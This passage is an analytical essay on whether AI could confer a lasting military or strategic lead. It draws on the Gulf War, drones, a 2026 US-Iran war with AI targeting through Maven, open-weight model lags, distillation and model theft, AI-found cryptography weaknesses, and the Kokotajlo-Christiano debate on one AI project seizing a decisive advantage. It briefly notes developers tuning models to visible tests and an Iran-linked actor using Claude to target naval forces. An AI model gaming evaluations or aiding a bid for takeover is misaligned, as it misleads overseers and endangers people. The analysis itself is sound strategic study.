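Biddle thinks technology alone cannot explain the result. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back, more than the German army had in all of Normandy in July 1944 (fewer than 500). The US Marines attacked mainly in 1960s tanks without the newest guns, armour or thermal sights, and still lost fewer tanks than the US Army did. In hundreds of mock battles at the army's desert training centre, American crews in modern tanks had almost always lost to a skilled opposing force with simulated T-72s, the Soviet tank that Iraq's elite units used.

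The poor quality of Iraqi troops doesn't fully explain the coalition's low losses either. The Israelis in 1967 and the British who fought the Italians in North Africa in 1941 also had much better troops than their opponents, but their loss rates were at least ten times higher than the coalition's.

Biddle argues that the new weapons made an opponent's mistakes far more damaging. His main example is the battle of 73 Easting, in the Iraqi desert. The Iraqi Republican Guard had piled sand around its vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away, and American shells went straight through them and the vehicles behind. Iraqi lookouts gave no warning. After weeks of air attacks, many tank crews apparently assumed that the first explosions came from aircraft and ran to their shelters, leaving their tanks empty.

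The Americans were skilled enough to exploit all this. They kept formation through a sandstorm, and 85% of their shots hit. The leading unit, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles, hit 69 Iraqi vehicles in about 40 minutes.

A more competent army would have denied them many of these opportunities. Thermal sights cannot detect a tank hidden below ground level, and no tank gun can shoot through enough solid earth to reach it. Biddle also used computer re-creations of the battle that varied each side's mistakes and equipment. He concludes that without the Iraqi errors, coalition casualties would probably have reached or exceeded the pre-war forecasts. The mock battles support this conclusion, though a simulation cannot prove it.

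The Gulf War is therefore a poor guide to what the same weapons would do against a capable rival. But Biddle's argument might apply less well to AI, because an AI system that planned better than human officers would give its owner more skill as well as better technology.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that even a perfect planner could win easily, because competent opponents avoid being predictable and the best available plan may still be a gamble. Germany defeated France in 1940 by attacking through the Ardennes forest, but the Allies might have cut off and surrounded the attackers if they had reacted sooner.

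The coalition freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in three weeks and overthrew him. The United States could not then impose the kind of government it wanted, a failure that Weisiger points out was not due to a lack of military power.

### How precise weapons became cheap

Other countries studied the American victory. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), the main lesson China's military drew was that its army, navy and air force had to fight together. The article argues that the Chinese military paid too little attention to the difference in skill between American and Iraqi forces.

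In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that the American lead is disappearing. Small drones use technology from the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates, so almost anyone can buy or build them. Iran learned to make cheap long-range attack drones and supplied thousands to Russia for its war in Ukraine. Russia has since built tens of thousands more from Iranian designs.

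The United States has also copied drones from Iran, a much poorer rival. *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the American LUCAS drone as a clone of Iran's Shahed.

Ukraine makes four million drones a year, and drones now cause most Russian casualties. Some can steer themselves for the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Others fly up to 600 miles without satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. Ukraine also attacked Russia's Black Sea Fleet with missiles and drone boats costing about $300,000 each, and had sunk 13 ships after two years of war.

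Neither side has gained a lasting advantage from drones. With so many overhead, both armies find it hard to gather troops for an attack. They protect themselves with jamming and simple nets, and whenever a weapon works especially well, the enemy concentrates on destroying or countering it. Weisiger expects the same with AGI-controlled weapons. Their owner would have to keep replacing them, so its factories' output would limit how much it could achieve.

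The American lead in precision strike lasted roughly thirty years, counting from 1991 to Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It was unusually large. Scharre cites another study by Biddle, of land wars between 1956 and 1992, in which opponents were on average less than three years apart in technology. Cheap civilian electronics did much to end the lead, although the United States remained far ahead of most countries in aircraft.

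### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day they struck more than 1,000 targets and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By the time the fighting stopped on 8 April, after 39 days, the United States had carried out more than 13,000 strikes and dominated the air over Iran.

Iran still launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Seven American service members died. Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, including an early-warning plane worth $300 million, and hit several radars. Iran also largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas.

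American and allied defences stopped many of the missiles and drones, but often at a very high price.

| Weapon | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Iranian Shahed attack drone | $7,000–$35,000 |
| Merops interceptor drone | $15,000 |
| Coyote interceptor drone | $125,000 |
| Patriot interceptor missile | $3.9 million |

Even at the higher estimate, a Shahed costs less than a hundredth as much as a Patriot interceptor. Firing the Patriot can still be worthwhile, since it may save an aircraft or a radar worth far more. The limited supply of interceptors was a bigger problem. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the United States started the war with 2,330 of its latest Patriot interceptors and used 1,060 to 1,430 of them in the first 39 days. Replacements take about three and a half years to arrive.

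By July, Stars and Stripes (2026) was reporting a CSIS estimate that the United States had only 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left. Its stock of THAAD interceptors had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278. Some of America's partners were even shorter of missiles. One estimate in Fox News suggested that Bahrain might have used up to 87% of its Patriots. The War Zone reports that the United States also fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles in its attacks, although it had recently been making fewer than 200 a year.

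Aschenbrenner cited an earlier Iranian attack on Israel, in which defenders stopped "99%" of some 300 missiles, as another example of superior technology. The 2026 war suggests that a defence can work very well against one attack and still be hard to sustain for months. Cheap interceptors such as Merops could make it easier to sustain, but the United States does not yet have enough of them.

The April ceasefire did not last. The two countries signed a preliminary agreement in June, but a week later an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship in the strait (Krauss, 2026, *The US and Iran have blown past red lines*). American strikes and Iranian retaliation followed, and the agreement had collapsed by mid-July. That month Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted.

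*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that used the strait. Khamenei's son had replaced him as leader.

Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than forty days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. Scharre disagrees, pointing out that the regime survived and kept control of the strait. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, regards the war as another failure of strategic air power, this time aided by AI. Cooper may be right that Iran is weaker, but the attacks in November make it hard to call the campaign decisive. The United States fought mainly from the air, however, so the war does not show what a full invasion would have achieved.

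### What AI contributed

American forces chose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on a single map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets for people to check. Maven then suggests aircraft or weapons for each strike, accounting for distance, fuel and time.

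Maven also includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They let staff ask questions in ordinary English and search for patterns among thousands of detections. During the war, Maven used Anthropic's Claude. Scharre thinks this was probably the first significant use of language models on the battlefield.

There is fairly good evidence that AI made American forces faster:

- CSIS says the 1,000 targets struck on the first day were ten times what was possible before Maven.
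- In army exercises in 2023–24, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.
- The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting warnings of threats to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

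These claims come largely from the armed forces and people close to the programme, and the comparison of staff numbers comes from an exercise. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well Maven performed in the war. But the reported gains are so large that AI probably saved a lot of time even if they are exaggerated.

Speed also had drawbacks. Arquilla calculates that at 500 targets a day, each target would get just under three minutes. Several teams can work at once, so some decisions must have taken longer, but he thinks officers were under too much pressure to question the software. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed about 150 people, including 120 children. Arquilla says that Maven used data from before the school opened and that nobody checked newer satellite images. The Pentagon has not published its investigation.

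Faster targeting is not necessarily more accurate, either. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians.

Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. This seems a reasonable explanation of what went wrong. AI helped the United States find and attack targets faster, but it did not produce more interceptors or force Iran to reopen the strait. The war cannot test Aschenbrenner's prediction that robot factories would make interceptors plentiful, because the United States had advanced software but ordinary factories.

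Iran may also have had help from AI. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reported in September that, according to Anthropic, an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. Scharre expects every military to have tools like Maven's language models soon, so he thinks how well each one uses them will matter more than who had them first.

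### Adopting a new weapon

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some militaries use an invention better than others, and he applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). According to the theory, the spread of a military innovation and its effect on the balance of power depend on two requirements.

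Financial and organisational barriers can slow the spread of a military innovation. Expensive hardware spreads slowly, especially if it has no civilian use, while commercial demand makes a technology cheaper and easier to get. A new method is also hard to adopt if it changes what a military regards as its main job or threatens the status of its leading officers. Strong militaries often find this especially difficult because they already do well with the old methods, so a weaker power that reorganises faster can overtake them.

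The British navy, for example, invented aircraft carriers in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships, and its admirals mainly wanted planes to help battleships find targets. Britain also put its air force in charge of naval aviation, which Scharre thinks slowed progress. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships. They turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own, and by the Second World War they were ahead of Britain.

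Most countries could not afford carriers, and money was not always enough to adopt carrier warfare. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China had worked on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent. Britain quickly lost its first-mover advantage, but the countries that learned to use carriers well kept their advantage for much longer.

Small drones are cheap and commercially available, so the financial barrier to adopting them is low. But the American armed forces are used to buying small numbers of expensive weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon launched a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, and it produced only hundreds. The US Army is acquiring 50,000 drones, a tiny fraction of Ukraine's annual output.

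Maven was much easier to adopt. Horowitz had predicted this in 2018, because software that sorts drone video speeds up work that analysts already do and does not threaten the status of fighter pilots. By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 users. One correct prediction is limited evidence, and it is often hard to judge whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. But the theory helps explain why the United States adopted AI targeting faster than cheap drones.

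Horowitz describes two possibilities for military AI in general. If it stays close to commercial AI, it will spread quickly and give the first user only a small advantage. If it depends on secret military research or very expensive computing, the leader's advantage could be larger and last longer. He was writing about AI for specific tasks, not superintelligence.

Horowitz also expected trained systems to need far less computing power to run than to develop, which would help them spread. Scharre points out that running the most advanced models on a large scale still takes enormous data centres. He compares compute to factory capacity in the industrial age.

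### Quantity against quality

AI may also change what kinds of forces are worth having. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) examine four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They suggest that the American military should use AI to field more weapons, deceive its enemies and make its networks harder to attack.

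The first contest matters most for the Gulf War comparison, because the coalition won with better weapons, not just more of them. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes an example from the report in which 950 drones defeat 300 excellent but more expensive fighter aircraft, even though each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone.

The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, which dates from around the First World War. Suppose two forces have A and B aircraft left, and each aircraft destroys enemy aircraft at a rate of a or b. Their losses over time are then

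dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle. A force's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and has more units that the enemy must destroy.

The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the drones have 1 × 950² = 902,500. When the last fighter is gone, the number of surviving drones is the square root of the difference, or about 304. The drone side therefore loses about 646 drones to destroy 300 fighters, only slightly more than two drones per fighter.

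A force whose units are one-ninth as good as the enemy's needs just over three times as many to win, so price matters a great deal. The report estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American Valkyrie would. At these prices, the 950 drones would cost about a third less in total than the 300 fighters. With equal budgets, the drones would win unless each fighter was more than about 22 times (4.7²) as lethal as a drone.

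Burdette and colleagues think nine to one is about the largest advantage in quality anyone could expect against a sophisticated opponent. They base this on a comparison of the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, with the American P-51 Mustang. That comparison is a weak basis for predicting what a superintelligence could design. A country that led in AI might also build the cheap drones itself, and could then have an advantage in both quality and quantity.

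The square law depends on several assumptions that real battles rarely meet:

- Every aircraft can attack any enemy aircraft from the start, and moves on to another as soon as it destroys one.
- All the aircraft on each side are identical, and their lethality stays constant.
- Nobody retreats, receives reinforcements or runs out of ammunition.
- Both sides fight until one has nothing left.

The first assumption is especially important because if only a few aircraft can fight at a time, the battle becomes a series of duels, and strength is quality multiplied by numbers. The fighters would then have a strength of 9 × 300 = 2,700 against the drones' 950, and would win with about 194 aircraft left. They might be able to fight this way if they found the drones first and attacked small groups from a distance. But fighters carry a limited number of missiles, and running out would favour the drones.

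### Hiding, command and cyberattack

Better sensors and faster analysis should make forces easier to find, but Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help forces hide as well. It could coordinate decoys, send false radio messages and schedule troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. Past deceptions, such as the imaginary armies that helped conceal the D-Day landings in 1944, often depended on a few talented people, but AI could make such methods routine.

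The report also gives a mathematical reason why finding targets may remain difficult. Combining information from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But an attacker may need only a good approximate answer, which NP-hardness does not rule out. The more persuasive point is that however intelligent a system is, it cannot recover information that the sensors never collected. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the report, has made a similar argument about the search for nuclear weapons.

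Some people expect a single AI general to command a whole army, while others expect swarms of drones to make their own decisions. The report favours the existing compromise, in which senior officers set the goals and local units choose how to reach them. Headquarters and front-line units each know things the other does not, and jamming or delays can keep them from sharing everything. AI could help both make decisions without removing this problem.

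In cyberspace, attackers currently have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. The report suggests that AI could reverse this by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws. Anthropic has tried to give defenders a head start by delaying the public release of its Mythos model and letting selected companies use it to find and fix weaknesses. But AI tools are also new targets for attackers. If an intruder gained control of the AI system guarding a network, the whole network could be exposed.

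## How long AI leads have lasted so far

The United States kept its lead in precision weapons for about thirty years, but leads in AI have so far lasted months, at least among the models that companies have released. Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the comparison also roughly shows how far China trails the United States.

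### Three or four months on general tests

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on an index that combines many tests into one score. That gap is similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the lag since January had averaged four months, or 8 points.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It measured how many days each open-weight model trailed the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

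The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Measured the same way, the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026. These figures show no clear trend.

Some people expected the gap to close completely. In *Prediction*, Dborin measured the gap in much the same way and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that Kimi was three months behind.

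The leading American companies are even closer to one another. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October Artificial Analysis gave 58 points to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 to Kimi, and 53 each to Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. No company led its nearest rival by more than three points.

### Why the tests disagree

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by early December Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 3 in October. Newer closed models may explain much of the wider gap, but Raschka warns that Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests between versions.

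No fixed set of tests can measure the gap between AI models over several years. Every good model eventually scores close to 100% on an old test, so the gap seems to vanish, while on a very hard new test the leader may be the only model that scores above zero. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore uses different tests for each era. By its measure, the open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 in 2023, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models took until July 2024 to close that gap. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

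Developers can also, deliberately or not, tune their models to do well on tests the developers can see. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks closed models are more robust and useful than open-weight models with similar scores.

The estimated lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, one estimate puts DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, 5 months behind a group of closed models that includes Gemini 3 Pro, but 8–9 months behind Grok 4 or GPT-5-Pro.

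The lag is also longer in some specialised areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs and six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

| Measured by | Date | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
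| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

These figures exclude unreleased models. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so counting all private models would not necessarily widen the gap, but nobody outside the companies can measure the private gap. The private lead is the one that matters for strategic advantage, since a government could use a model that the public has never seen.

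### How followers catch up

OpenAI did not explain in detail how it trained o1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, but DeepSeek built a rival within months. According to Epoch AI, the rival cost about a thirtieth as much. DeepSeek then published the model and an account of its training, so other developers could learn from its method instead of working it out themselves.

In distillation, a developer sends a strong AI model huge numbers of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This copies much of the stronger model's ability without repeating the research behind it. American companies and security agencies have accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale.

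According to the Chinese DoNews column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Chinese companies released little of note for more than two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and many people concluded that they had depended on copying. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and nearly caught up. The column treats this as a vindication of Chinese developers, but the evidence is weak either way. Two months is a short gap between major models, and Moonshot could have used answers it had collected from Anthropic's models before the defences improved.

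Releasing a model's weights spreads its capabilities faster than any other legal channel, because anyone who downloads them has the whole trained model and the developer cannot take it back. Running the model still requires hardware, but sometimes not much. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

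People take methods with them when they change jobs, as gun founders and textile workers did. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies are now close competitors. It is hard to say how much of any particular advance spread this way, but such moves make a lasting lead over other American companies less likely.

Finally, someone can steal a model by copying the files that contain its parameters. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted it online about a week later. A thief would not learn from a stolen model how to build the next one, much as the Soviet Union still needed uranium after Klaus Fuchs gave it bomb designs. But if the model was good at research, it could help the thief work that out.

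### How well the barriers work

The leading American companies have far more compute than most of their rivals, but so far this has helped them pull ahead less than one might expect. According to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*, Lambert was surprised that closed models had not widened their lead over open ones, given how much more compute their developers had for training and research. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he suggests that closed models could pull ahead by learning continuously from their users' feedback. Developers do not see most of that feedback when people download a model and run it themselves.

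The United States has tried to preserve the difference in compute through export controls. In October 2022 it barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H800, to comply with the rules, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The government banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. But in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

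The controls have not kept Chinese models more than a few months behind on general tests. They may have kept those models from catching up, but nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips. The controls may also limit how many copies of a model a country can run more than they limit how good its best model is. A country with a slightly worse model and a tenth of the hardware would be much further behind in usable AI labour than in test scores.

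A company can also withhold a model altogether. This prevents others from downloading or distilling it, but not from making the same advance on their own.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public so that selected companies could fix their software first. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the model could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of programs without human help. OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company at first limited the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, while preparing to release the rest broadly.

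A head start of this kind cannot last long. In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of advanced AI cyberattacks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes their warning: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter with a similar warning in August. The letter calls the time available "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). If Epoch AI's estimate for cyber capabilities is right, that window lasts six or seven months.

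Fixing a flaw can also help attackers find it. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before most users receive the update, so an attacker can study a change, work out what flaw it fixes and attack people who still have the old version. Epoch AI tested this with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, which cost roughly $1,000 each and required only one click from the victim.

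Glasswing therefore best protects organisations that can install updates within days. A hospital or water company with old equipment may be no safer when someone else discovers the flaw, and may be worse off once the fix is public.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In late 2026 AI systems found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, the mathematics that protects communications all over the internet. These weaknesses are broader than software flaws, which are usually specific to one program. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

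Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for protecting America's most sensitive networks, had urged the operators of those networks to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. This newer cryptography is designed to resist quantum computers, which could in theory break the older systems. The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards, which use different mathematics.

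Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery through classified channels. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

Outside experts have tried to infer from the NSA's advice which systems are weak. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks the problem is in elliptic-curve cryptography with 256-bit keys (Valsorda 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). The NSA told operators to look for several methods it does not approve, and its description covers the popular 256-bit curves but not the larger 384-bit one. The agency still accepts RSA, an older system whose security probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

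In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer starts from a public point on a curve and adds the point to itself a secret number of times, using a special kind of addition. It publishes the result, and an attacker has to work backwards to the secret number. For an n-bit curve, the best publicly known attack on an ordinary computer takes about

2^(n/2) steps

A 256-bit curve therefore requires about 2^128 steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. If a new method reduced the work to 2^80 steps, a made-up figure, the same machine would need two weeks. The attack could still be expensive, as Valsorda suspects, in which case only a few governments and large companies could use it.

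Interpretations of the advice differ. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk, according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The computer scientist Steven Bellovin instead takes the NSA's acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring, in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026). Valsorda's reading fits the details of the advice best, but neither company has confirmed it.

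These findings are separate from the papers that Anthropic published on 30 November about lattice cryptography, the mathematics used in the new standards. The main result of those papers is a theoretical attack that needs a quantum computer, which Bellovin suggests would have to be impossibly large. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the NCSC advised organisations to carry on with their existing plans. In July, Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of the common cipher AES. Neither of these July results affected systems in use.

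### What a secret holder could have gained

If a government had found the December weaknesses first, told nobody, and turned them into a practical attack, it could have read the messages of foreign officials, companies and armed forces. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, cautions that a mathematical breakthrough is very different from an attack that can read real traffic. A practical attack could also have exposed old messages, because spies already record encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it later. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more.

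The owner could also have forged digital signatures to impersonate websites or disguise malicious software as a genuine update. It might have stolen bitcoins, which a 256-bit curve protects. But conspicuous theft or sabotage would have alerted the victims, so quiet spying would have preserved the advantage for longer.

A state that quietly used the weaknesses to spy could have gained a major intelligence advantage, but it would still have been far from world domination. According to Whitehouse, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, which would have limited the spying. Knowing an enemy's plans can help win battles, as it did for Germany at Tannenberg, but it does not destroy the enemy's missiles or supply troops to occupy its territory.

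Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA did have this advantage. In 2015, the agency dropped a 256-bit curve from its approved list and told suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. It later opposed combining elliptic curves with post-quantum methods, which Wang thinks makes most sense if it knew the curves were weak.

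There are more ordinary explanations. The NSA said in 2015 that it was worried about quantum computers. It now allows the combined methods as a quick fix, which Valsorda takes as a sign that its earlier objection really was about keeping systems simple. Whitehouse also called the discovery new, though he might not know everything the NSA knows. But if Wang is right, the United States had the secret for eleven years and still could not impose its will on China, Russia or even Iran.

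A new secret of this kind would probably not last nearly as long today. Two companies found the weaknesses separately "in recent months", although they have not said how far apart. Wang thinks Chinese models might find the same weaknesses within a few months. That estimate fits the measured gaps between released models, but a rival would have to match unreleased models, which could take longer. The NSA's advice might speed rivals up, because it shows roughly where to look.

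How quickly defenders respond also depends on whether they know about the weaknesses. The NCSC wants the most important British systems to switch cryptography by the end of 2030. Companies moved much faster after the warning. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their switches forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) adds that Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027 and that Chrome will stop trusting one common use of a 256-bit curve in March 2027. A government that kept the weaknesses secret might therefore have had about four years against well-defended targets if nobody else found them, and perhaps a year if somebody did. Messages it had already recorded would stay readable indefinitely.

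The US government chose to warn people, but it knows the details and could still use them against foreign systems that have not switched. It has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for spying, but Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, doubts that the process weighs the two fairly. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has made AI companies stop research on breaking cryptography and has proposed rules for future work. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) describes a report in The Information that OpenAI had already told its staff to avoid such research.

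Soghoian thinks stopping the companies is unwise and will not work. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the joint statement cites, argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Restrictions in one country might even let a foreign laboratory find the next weakness first.

The timing was unusually good for the defenders. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, wrote that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old ones. The US standards agency had spent years developing replacements and published the first of them in 2024, two years before the companies announced the threat. They were ready in time only because their designers had been worried about quantum computers. By comparison, castle owners in the fifteenth century waited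 about ninety years for a fortress that could resist siege guns.

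## Could an AI lead grow instead of shrinking?

Followers in AI have so far caught up within months by copying the leader, hiring its staff or rediscovering its methods. People who expect AI to bring dominance can accept this and still argue that AI could speed up its own improvement while copying stays at roughly human speed, because spies, job changes and smuggling depend on people. A lead of a few months would then represent much more progress than it does now.

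### Three years at a hundred times the speed

Daniel Kokotajlo made a version of this argument in 2019, a year before he compared AI takeover to the Spanish conquests. He started from a prediction by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people thought this ruled out a decisive strategic advantage, because many competitors had shared in the Industrial Revolution and kept one another in check.

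Kokotajlo replied that nobody at the time had got far enough ahead. Warships became obsolete every decade or so, and he thought that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a 3-year lead would equal 30 to 300 years of progress at the old speed. He thought a 3-year lead was possible because the Soviet Union, despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project, took four more years to build a bomb. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

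In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The leading project therefore stays ahead as long as it has more secrets than any other single project, even if the rest of the world combined makes more discoveries.

One reader doubted the military comparison, arguing that if the Germany of 1939 had travelled back to 1910, its tanks would soon have run out of fuel because Europe could not yet produce enough. The reader added that American forces in Afghanistan had equipment about 30 years ahead of their opponents', but the invasion still ended in political defeat.

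The first of Christiano's two main objections was that advanced companies depend on trade. They pay to use one another's private inventions, and they need machines, energy and materials from the rest of the economy. A project that kept everything to itself would earn less, so it could buy less, and projects that traded would overtake it.

Christiano also thought that AI progress came mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, and much less from the secrets of a few brilliant people. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and would look more like a coalition of states than a laboratory. But he agreed that a major power could pull ahead and easily win a war, and that it could do so in less and less time if progress accelerated.

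Kokotajlo answered that investors might pay for several years of secrecy, or a government might tax the whole economy to fund it. A company can also sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Distillation makes this harder with AI models.

While drafting a fuller response to his critics, Kokotajlo decided that his original argument contained a big mistake, and he never published the improved version he had promised. One weak point is the assumption that a lead can stay three years long while everyone speeds up. If the follower's research also becomes ten times faster, work that used to take three years takes under four months. The lead then gets shorter in months but contains the same amount of progress. A lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than its followers, or if the followers depend on slow methods such as spying.

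### When bigger economies grow faster

Tom Davidson considers a peaceful route to dominance in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he calls speculative. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio.

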